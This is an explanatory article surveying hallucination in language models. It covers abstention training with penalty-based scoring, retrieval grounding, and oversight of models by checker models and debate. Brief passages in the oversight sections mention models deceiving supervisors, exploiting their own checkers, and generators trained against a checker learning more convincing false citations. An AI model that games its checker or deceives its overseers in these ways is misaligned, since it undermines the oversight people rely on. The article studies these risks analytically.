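# Hallucination mitigation, retrieval grounding and model-based oversight of language models, and whether they can be combined

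## The three lines of research and the problem they share

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on a very large body of writing, it can answer questions, summarize documents and hold a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers are nearly always fluent, but some are false and others cite sources that do not support them. Researchers call such output hallucination, and three lines of research try to prevent or detect it. The first changes the model so that it makes fewer errors and says "I don't know" more often. The second bases answers on documents found by a search. The third uses other models to check the output. The three lines began separately and still use different benchmarks and definitions of failure.

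### How a fluent answer can be false

A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes in the question and the answer so far, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. A decoding rule then picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The computation then starts again. For a question q and an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

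P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it, not whether the finished sentence is true. True continuations are often probable because the training text repeats them, and later training makes the answers that people or automatic graders prefer more probable. But where the training text contains little about a subject, the probable continuation may resemble a correct answer only in form, and there are statistical reasons to expect errors on facts that the text rarely states.

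Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a past court decision holding that a landlord who accepts late rent can no longer evict the tenant for the delay. Legal citations have a rigid form, with two party names, a volume, a page and a year. A model can fill each slot with likely tokens and produce a case that does not exist. All later tokens then depend on the invented name, so the model may go on to summarize the facts and quote the judge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a snowball effect, in which the model elaborates on a flawed premise to keep the text coherent. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) notes that older n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, often produced nonsense, and that the fluency of modern models has made errors harder to spot.

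### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that its stated source does not support. Factuality is a statement's agreement with the world, and faithfulness is its agreement with the documents the model received or cites.

The lawyer's request can fail in three ways that show the difference between factuality and faithfulness. If the model invents a case, the answer fails on factuality, and no document exists for it to be faithful to. If the model cites a real decision that contains no such ruling, the answer fails on faithfulness. This error is harder to catch, since a lawyer who looks up the citation will find it. The legal proposition may still be true, if some other court did rule that way. If the model accurately repeats a legal digest that misreports the decision, the answer is faithful to its source but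 wrong, and a test that only compares the two will pass it.

The reverse also happens. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may well be accurate but is not in the reference text. They call this an extrinsic hallucination, which the source cannot confirm, as opposed to an intrinsic one, which contradicts the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. The added detail could therefore be a hallucination in one taxonomy and not in the other.

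This looseness is common in the literature. Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported doing so in their own work.

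Abstention means declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", instead of guessing. It leaves a lawyer without a precedent but does not send her to court with a false one. A benchmark that counts only correct answers scores abstentions and wrong answers alike as failures. Hazel Kim and colleagues tested how an invitation to abstain changes a model's errors. They put factual questions to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in about ten rewordings each, and sorted the questions that the models first got wrong. In 36 percent of these, the error persisted with full confidence under every rewording, which the team calls confabulation. In 2 percent, the model expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, the shares became 4 and 32 percent. Their labelling rule exaggerates the change, since a single "I don't know" among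 the rewordings is enough to move a question out of the confabulation class. Still, a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows whether the test invited abstention and how it scored it.

Sensible abstention depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a calibrated model is 90 percent confident in each of a set of answers, about nine in ten are correct. A model can know little about property law and still be well calibrated about it. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of systems that act through software tools, that a calibrated confidence score helps little if the user cannot tell what it refers to. For the lawyer, 90 percent confidence that a case exists is very different from 90 percent confidence that it contains the ruling.

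### Three remedies and their origins

Research on changing the model to reduce hallucination grew out of work on summarization and dialogue, where "hallucination" first meant content unfaithful to a given source. Summarizers that rewrite a text in new words hallucinated more than those that only select sentences from it. When general-purpose models began to answer from what they had learned in training, without a source, researchers shifted towards judging correctness against facts about the world. Researchers in this line retrain the model, change its decoding rule or teach it to abstain.

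Some hold that this can never be enough. Cossio relays a proof from the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*, which treats the truth as a computable function f with one correct output for each input string s, and the model at training stage i as another computable function, h[i]. The model hallucinates if at every stage there is some s for which h[i](s) ≠ f(s). The proof lists all stages of all the models in question and uses a diagonal argument to construct an f that differs from each of them on at least one input. Cossio concludes that retrieval and human intervention are indispensable, but the proof does not establish this. It constructs f only to differ from the listed models, so f need not resemble law or medicine, and the definition counts "I don't know" as an error wherever f has an answer. A model joined to a fixed library and an automatic checker is itself a computable function, so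 the same argument applies to the combination. The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfection for any such machine, but it does not show how often a given one will err.

Supplying the model with documents became a research line of its own in 2020, when researchers at Facebook and their academic collaborators introduced retrieval-augmented generation. In this approach, also called retrieval grounding, a search finds relevant passages and the model answers from them, often with citations. It helps most clearly when the model lacks the fact altogether. Of the 14 methods that Hazel Kim and colleagues tested, only the group that brought in external knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the confabulations it flagged, about a fifth. That figure is rough because the group contained only three methods. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026), a survey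 from within this line of research, warns that outdated, irrelevant or unverifiable passages can also mislead the model into new kinds of hallucination. In the lawyer's case, searching real decisions should make invented ones rarer. It does less to stop the model from misreading a decision, and it is also how a faulty digest can get into the answer.

The third remedy leaves the generator, the model that writes the answer, as it is and adds a checker, which is any model that assesses another model's output, whether as judge, critic, monitor or grader. Model-based oversight is the use of checkers to supervise a model where people cannot review everything. Much of the work on checkers comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues posed the problem of scalable oversight, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated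 AI Research* (2026) summarizes as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Three proposals followed in 2018. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue before a judge. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, and Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that these last two methods split hard evaluations into simpler ones that people can supervise.

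Checkers also have a second, more practical origin. From 2023 researchers used strong models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are expensive and older automatic metrics could not capture qualities such as coherence or factual accuracy, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) recounts. These model judges have spread further than scalable oversight, the other origin. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

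### Why the lines grew apart

Research on hallucination usually starts from questions with known answers, and failure means giving a wrong one. Hazel Kim and colleagues, for example, used two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Work on retrieval adds another kind of failure, a statement that the documents do not support. Oversight research starts instead from cases where the supervisor does not have the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Failure there means that the weaker system approves something it should have rejected.

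The measurements differ accordingly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) scores supervision protocols, comparing debate with consultancy and propaganda. Another test, sandwiching, uses tasks on which a model does better than laypeople but worse than experts. Laypeople work on the tasks with the model, and experts judge the result. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates sandwiching with a score of 78.0 for people and model together, against 65.6 for the model alone and 66.0 for the people alone. Such scores measure whether a procedure helps the supervisor, not how often the model hallucinates, and a hallucination rate doesn't show whether a supervisor without the answer key would have noticed the errors.

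Oversight research studies mistakes as well as deceit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), an oversight paper, is about systematic errors that nobody detects in research done by AI systems, and such errors can occur without any intent to mislead. The lawyer's misread precedent is a small example of this kind of error.

### How surveys divide the field

General surveys of hallucination treat retrieval as one remedy among several. Alansari and Luqman divide the ways of reducing hallucination into prompting, retrieval, reasoning techniques and changes to the model itself. They classify detection methods separately, and include retrieval there too as a way of finding errors. Cossio groups retrieval with tool use and fine-tuning as "architectural" strategies, and lists guardrails, which constrain a model from outside, under "systemic" ones. *Attribution Techniques*, which focuses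 on retrieval, argues that general surveys fail to connect remedies with the causes of hallucination specific to retrieval systems.

Such classifications need some caution. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) compare ten earlier surveys on 13 aspects. They report that none of the ten covers detection and that their own survey covers all 13 aspects. However, Alansari and Luqman describe a 2023 survey by Ye and colleagues as offering a taxonomy of detection, and the ten include a survey under the same name and year-range.

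Surveys of oversight research divide the field differently. HyunJin Kim and colleagues organize theirs around sandwiching, debate, feedback from AI in place of human feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The dangers they stress are deception, biased feedback and models that exploit their own checkers. Factual accuracy comes up mainly in connection with debate, for instance in a 2023 experiment where several copies of a model reached better answers by debating, and neither hallucination nor retrieval is among the survey's categories. Other reviews use different categories. *AI Alignment* (2023) divides its field into training systems to be aligned and gathering evidence that they are. Syed and colleagues mention that hallucination can lead a software agent to take a wrong action, and they list access-controlled retrieval among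 privacy measures. They also use "faithfulness" for the match between a model's stated reasoning and its actual computation, which has nothing to do with source documents.

Whether the three lines can make one system is therefore an open question. Some look for the remedy in the model, others in the documents or the checker, while advocates of a layered system would apply several of these safeguards to the same answer. Alansari and Luqman lean toward layering. They find no single method sufficient and think hybrids the most promising, but their hybrids combine retrieval with prompting, reasoning and training, and leave out the debate protocols of oversight research. Others think that reducing factual errors and supervising stronger systems are different problems, so success with one may not carry over to the other. Much depends on whether the safeguards fail on different cases. A checker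 that learned from the same text as the generator may find the same invented precedent plausible. Giving the checker the court records might help if it reads them correctly, and training the generator to satisfy the checker might produce better citations or more convincing false ones.

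## Change the model so that it errs less and admits ignorance

If the way developers train and grade models produces confident false answers, changing how they do so can prevent many of those answers, leaving fewer for a search engine or a checker to correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements unavoidable, and that benchmarks then discourage developers from getting rid of them.

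### Errors from the first stage of training

Pretraining, the first stage, fits a model to a very large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model would produce errors even if that text contained none. Their proof uses the model's probabilities to sort valid statements from false ones. A model that writes few errors must also sort them well, so it will make errors where the two are hard to tell apart.

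Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. D(x) is the probability of a text x in the training data and M(x) its probability under the model. The training data are free of errors, so D(E) = 0, and the model's error rate is M(E). Now set an "is it valid?" test. Half of its items come from the training data, and the other half are random picks from E. The model becomes a classifier if one counts a text as valid whenever M(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. The theorem is

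M(E) ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because a false text that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate. The classifier can also reject valid texts because the model gives them too little probability. The model and the training data assign nearly the same total probability to texts below the threshold, and δ is the difference. Valid texts below the threshold each have a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the model's probability below the threshold falls on errors.

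Both corrections are usually small. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the first correction is about half a percentage point. Training keeps δ small. If δ were large, training would scale the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down to fit the data better.

For facts without any pattern, the bound becomes more concrete. Suppose that each question has one correct answer, which nature picks at random and independently of all the others, and that this answer has only one written form. Suppose also that the model faces the same mix of questions as the training data. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that are the only answered example of their question. For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

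error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The bound is looser for small training sets, because the third term lowers it by about 12 percentage points at a million examples and 1.5 points at a hundred million.

The model does not necessarily get the facts it saw only once wrong. The number of such facts is used to estimate how many facts it never saw, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a program that memorizes every fact in its training data and guesses only about the others, yet still has an error rate close to s.

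Real training text contains falsehoods, and real users ask questions that differ from those in the training data. Both departures from the assumptions should add errors, so the lower bound should still hold. The assumption that the facts follow no pattern is stronger. It suits birthdays better than court rulings, which partly follow from statutes and earlier rulings. The bound also does not explain some familiar errors. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though publications usually appear several times in the training text, on publishers' pages and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The lawyer's invented precedent may be an error of this kind.

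A better model can fix some of these errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

The bound also applies only to models that stay close to their training text. A program that answers from a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the program says "I don't know" far more often than the training text does, which makes δ large. The later stages of training have to move a model in this direction. This breaks calibration in the theorem's narrow sense, a match between the model's output and its training text, but it need not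 harm the match between confidence and correctness.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Suppose a benchmark awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so answering is the better choice however small p is. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing someone's birthday at random, which earns 1/365 of a point on average.

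Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors.

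A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

The confidence threshold t is 50 percent when the penalty L is 1, 75 percent when L is 3, and 90 percent when L is 9. If a model is 80 percent confident in a precedent, its expected score for naming it is 0.6 points when L is 1 and 0.2 when L is 3. When L is 9, the expected score is -1, so the model should abstain. A grader can get the same behaviour without deductions by giving t points for an abstention, one for a correct answer and none for a wrong one.

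Exams for people have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and they call such a question an open rubric. They also want established benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, since a separate hallucination test has little influence alongside dozens of accuracy scores.

To test the effect of this, they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table compares the results of giving a single answer with the results of using this check. All values are percentages or points out of 100, and the share of wrong answers was calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

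| Model | Correct, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Score, stated penalty 0 | Score, stated penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a rubric, the check removed about two thirds of the errors of three models and a third of Claude's, but all four lost accuracy. A developer who watches accuracy would therefore leave the check out. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also raised scores without the check. When graders deducted a point per error in both cases, mentioning the deduction in the question raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

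The gain at penalty zero deserves less weight. In that setting, the researchers instructed the model always to answer, so they replaced the agreement test with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The extra one or two points come from that choice, so they do not show that abstaining has no downside.

The experiment shows which scores would make a developer want such a check. Training for these scores may not make a model hallucinate less in ordinary use, because users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede.

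### Training a model to abstain

Several groups have applied the penalty during training instead of in the benchmark. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored higher. In GRPO, a common variant, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the average for that set.

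A binary reward gives an abstention and a hallucination the same score, so when a group of sampled responses contains one of each, training favors neither over the other. A ternary reward scores the abstention higher, for instance by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. *TruthRL* (2025) compares the two and finds that the binary reward quickly drove abstention to almost zero, while the ternary reward preserved it. In groups that contained a correct answer, the ternary reward reduced abstention, as it should. According to *TIAR* (2026), earlier work on ternary rewards reduced hallucination rates by 19.1 percent.

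In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and r for abstaining, and they varied r. They used about 8,000 questions for training and about a hundred for testing. One dataset, MedMCQA, consists of medical entrance questions with four options, to which the team added "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above (1 + r)/2. At r = −0.5 this threshold is 25 percent, the accuracy of random guessing among the four original options, and neither model abstained.

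At r = 0.3, the threshold is 65 percent. With this setting, the trained Qwen declined 41 percent of the questions and answered 10.3 percent wrong, compared with 27.3 percent for the untrained model with the same "I don't know" option. Its correct answers also fell, from 65.4 to 48.0 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, both versions score about 38. If it loses three times as many, the trained model scores 17 and the untrained one −16.

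Granite did worse, declining 78 percent of the questions at r = 0 and answering "I don't know" to every one at r = 0.3. *KARL* (2026) offers an explanation for such collapses. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so an abstention always scores above the group's average. The algorithm therefore keeps reinforcing abstention, and the model stops attempting answers before it has learned to get them right. Weak models are especially prone to this because they get few questions right to begin with.

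Mathematics problems without answer options posed the opposite difficulty. The untrained Granite almost never said "I don't know" there, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. It still raised the share of correct answers from 46 to 66 percent, and the other 34 percent were wrong. Jha and colleagues then tried training the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30 percent of the answers. This version abstained on 39 percent of the problems and got 26 percent wrong, but only 35 percent right. It had not learned when to abstain, since even among the problems it attempted, it was right less often than the version that never abstained (57 against 66 percent).

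A fixed reward also trains the model to use the same threshold for every user. *TIAR* describes work by Wu and colleagues in which the user sets a risk level t between 0 and 1, and an abstention earns 2t − 1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1, the best policy is to answer exactly when the probability of being right, p, is greater than t. This turns the open rubric into a training signal. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that models also began to abstain when trained with a binary reward, computed by a checker with retrieved documents.

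### Reading uncertainty from samples and activations

The threshold rule needs an estimate of p, which can be estimated from the model's stated confidence or from how much its answers vary across repeated attempts. If a model names the same precedent in all ten attempts, it is more likely to be right than if it names ten different ones. The agreement check on SimpleQA is a minimal version of this method that uses two samples.

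Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. One samples several answers, groups those that mean the same and computes −Σ f log f, where f is the share of answers in each group. The value is zero if all answers agree and grows as they diverge. Grouping by meaning keeps "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as a disagreement.

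A third place to look is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a question. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to predict, for example, whether the question has an answer. Probes often correctly identify a question as unanswerable even when the model goes on to answer it, so the activations contain information that the model's response doesn't reflect.

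Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the reason in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones came with a reading passage that lacked the needed fact. For the first token of each reply, the researchers subtracted the model's highest score for a token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know" from its highest score for a token that begins a substantive answer. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

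The margin was higher for a randomly chosen answerable question than for a randomly chosen unanswerable one an average of 81 percent of the time (this measure is called AUROC, and chance is 50 percent). But 11 to 41 percent of unanswerable questions, depending on the model, still had a positive margin.

The margin is very nearly a sum of contributions from the model's parts, so the team could test which parts mattered. They attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which carries information between tokens, and to each processing block in between. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open or close all the gates. Parts promote answering if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention if their gates stayed shut under pressure to open. These two groups together made up a median of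 5 percent of the parts tested.

The parts that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention come later and often fail to reverse the accumulated push toward answering. Moderately amplifying the late parts reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30 to 20 percent but raised needless abstentions from 32 to 42 percent. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate the unwarranted answers. Removing the early parts flipped many more decisions from abstaining to answering than the other way round, and the margin became much less useful for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. It would therefore be too simple to say that the early parts push toward answering and the late parts weakly oppose them.

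The practical result is stronger than the finding about the model's internal parts. A small classifier that used only the contributions of these parts decided correctly in 81 percent of cases, 12 points better than the model's own margin, and needless abstentions fell from 32 to 13 percent. Its AUROC was 86 percent, compared with 84 for HaMI (a probe that uses full activations) and 53 for semantic entropy. The comparison with semantic entropy is somewhat unfair, because that method relies on differences between sampled answers, and a model can answer an unanswerable question the same way every time.

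Nguyen and colleagues make claims only about unanswerable questions and do not address wrong answers to answerable ones. Their method also requires access to a model's internals and labelled training examples, and the largest model they tried had 35 billion parameters.

### How current models score

The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) already penalizes errors. It was built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools, and are told in the prompt that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty L is 1. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined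 every question would have come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Scores have risen a lot since then, even though the current edition dropped questions that had become too easy. As of October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Developers could have trained on the public questions, but across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average.

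The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how many of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and its score of 46 implies that it answers about 22 percent of all questions wrongly. Since it fails to answer 32 percent correctly, its hallucination rate is about 69 percent, although only about a quarter of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which together with its score implies that it answers about 59 percent of questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly.

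Fable would rank first on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 3 per error, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45, mostly because Fable is more willing to guess. Accuracy rankings don't show this difference, as expected from the incentive argument.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, on a leaderboard for the first edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer, which for a model of that size is most of the test. OpenAI sees an advantage in this, because a model that knows no Māori can easily say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how far its knowledge reaches.

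### How much abstention can repair

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable. They start from the diagonal argument that Cossio also describes and extend it to claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs. The printed proof does not establish this extension, because its indexing formula, k mod (k + 1), always equals k and so reaches each model only once. An index that reaches every model infinitely often would repair the proof.

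Their next argument uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so one that must always answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. The argument depends on this requirement to answer. A system that ran the program for a million steps, then replied "yes" if it had stopped and "I don't know" otherwise, would never be wrong. They also argue that a finite model cannot store an unlimited number of patternless facts. This limit guarantees that the model will not know some facts, but it can abstain instead of giving a false answer.

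Abstaining can make a model less useful. The table of questions with a calculator is never wrong, but hardly anyone would want to use it. On SimpleQA, the agreement check reduced the four models' correct answers by between 3 and 13 points, and Qwen lost 17 in training. Whether abstaining is worth the lost answers also depends on the setting. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a wrong load limit for a lift. A lawyer might want a threshold of 90 percent or more when drafting a court filing, but none when collecting leads that she will look up anyway. A stated threshold can serve both uses, though it cannot make up for a poor estimate of p. If a model's confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones, it can avoid errors only by also withholding correct answers. A better signal can reduce this loss, as the drop in needless abstentions from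 32 to 13 percent shows.

The hardest cases are when a model is confident but wrong. Suppose it reports 95 percent confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60 percent of them right. With a penalty of L = 3, it will answer them all and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Something similar happened on SimpleQA, where all four models scored below zero without the check at stated penalties of 3 and 9. Each would have done better by declining every question. Three of the four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

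Repeated sampling does not catch errors that a model makes consistently. After the agreement check, 9 to 20 percent of all SimpleQA answers were still wrong, and two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's errors remained. The confabulations that Hazel Kim and colleagues recorded are errors of this kind. If the training text repeats a falsehood, a model may learn it as firmly as any fact, and neither its confidence nor the agreement among its answers will reveal the error. Correcting such an error requires information from outside the model.

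Search can supply that information, but a model must still abstain when it doesn't find an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when a search is inconclusive. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge of its own to search well, for example to recognize what an acronym in the question refers to. If a lawyer's research tool finds no ruling on late rent, it still depends on the model to report that it found none.

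## Tie the answer to retrieved documents

A model that abstains well still leaves the lawyer without her precedent. Retrieval grounding can supply facts that the model never learned.

A model's own knowledge stops at the date its training text ends. For GPT-5 that was 30 September 2024, more than ten months before OpenAI released the model, according to *HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for answers with citations. Teaching the model about a ruling from last week would take more training, while adding the ruling to a searchable library, or removing one that has been withdrawn, takes minutes and doesn't change the model. Retrieval also avoids the statistical limit that Kalai and colleagues derived for facts a model has to recall, because a model with the right page in its prompt can read the answer from that single document.

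A source also makes an answer easier to check. If a model states that accepting late rent bars eviction but cites no authority, the lawyer has to research the question from scratch. If it names its source and the page, she can read that page and see whether the answer comes from an appeals court or a tenant's blog.

### From question to citation

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of a retrieval system splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, and builds an index. A keyword index records which passages contain each word. Many systems add a second index made by an embedding model, which converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The model is trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings.

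When a question arrives, the system turns it into a query. A language model may first reword it, for example from "Can he still evict her if he took the rent late?" to "acceptance of late rent, waiver of right to evict". The embedding model converts the query into a vector q, and the search compares q with the vector d of each passage, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

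The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This method can find a ruling that contains "tenancy" and "arrears" when the query contains "lease" and "late rent". Keyword search is better at finding exact strings, such as case numbers, so many systems use both.

The search may return a hundred candidate passages. A slower model then reads the query together with each passage, scores its relevance, and keeps the best few. The score doesn't measure truth or legal authority, so a blog post about late rent can rank above a supreme court opinion that uses older vocabulary.

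Next, a program puts the chosen passages into the prompt, each with a label, and adds an instruction to answer from them and cite the labels. The generator then writes its answer as usual, but the probability of each token also depends on the passages.

Retrieved passages raise the probability of tokens that agree with them, often greatly. They do not exclude other tokens, and what the model learned in training still affects every choice. The model also generates the citation, by writing a label that the program turns into a link. In such a system the link nearly always leads to a real document, but that document may not support the sentence.

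Failures in search and reading add up. If the search finds the decisive passage for 90 percent of questions and the model reads it correctly in 90 percent of those cases, only 81 percent of the answers rest on a decisive passage that was read correctly.

### When the model decides what to look up

In the process described so far, the system searches once and the model answers from whatever that search returns. In agentic search, the model directs the search. It writes a query, a program runs it and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then chooses whether to open a document, search again or answer. The cycle repeats until the model answers or reaches a step limit.

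Searching in several steps suits legal research, where decisions cite one another. A first search for late rent might find a recent ruling that mentions an older one in passing. The model can then open the older ruling, find the relevant passage, and search for any later decisions that overturned it. A single search with the original question might miss the older ruling and the decisions that overturned it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a connector that lets AI assistants search this way in CourtListener, a database run by Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records.

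The model also decides when to stop searching. If training has rewarded it for guessing, it may stop after one weak result and fill in the rest from memory. An early mistake can also affect later queries, much as errors can spread through a chain of agents.

### What search changed in HalluHard

*HalluHard* is one of the few tests that compare the same models with and without web search on long answers. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answered an opening question, a second language model read the conversation and wrote a follow-up question. It did this twice, for three turns in total. The instructions for the legal questions required a citation at the end of every sentence that relied on an authority.

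To save money, Fan and colleagues graded only 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three domains. A model extracted the claims that each answer attached to a source, ignoring sources that the answer only listed. The researchers took up to five claims from each response, or at most 1,500 per domain. A judge model then searched the web and opened the full text of each source, including PDFs, where it could. It checked whether the source existed exactly as cited and whether it fully supported the claim. A wrong year or page number was enough to fail the first check, and partial support failed the second. Abstentions and claims whose sources the judge could not open did not count as hallucinations.

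Programming needed a different method because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same response. GPT-5-mini with web search read every response in 200 conversations and flagged each response that had at least one faulty installation step, import or function call. The programming figures in the table are shares of responses, while the others are shares of claims. Each cell gives the hallucination rate in percent, first without search and then with it.

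| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |
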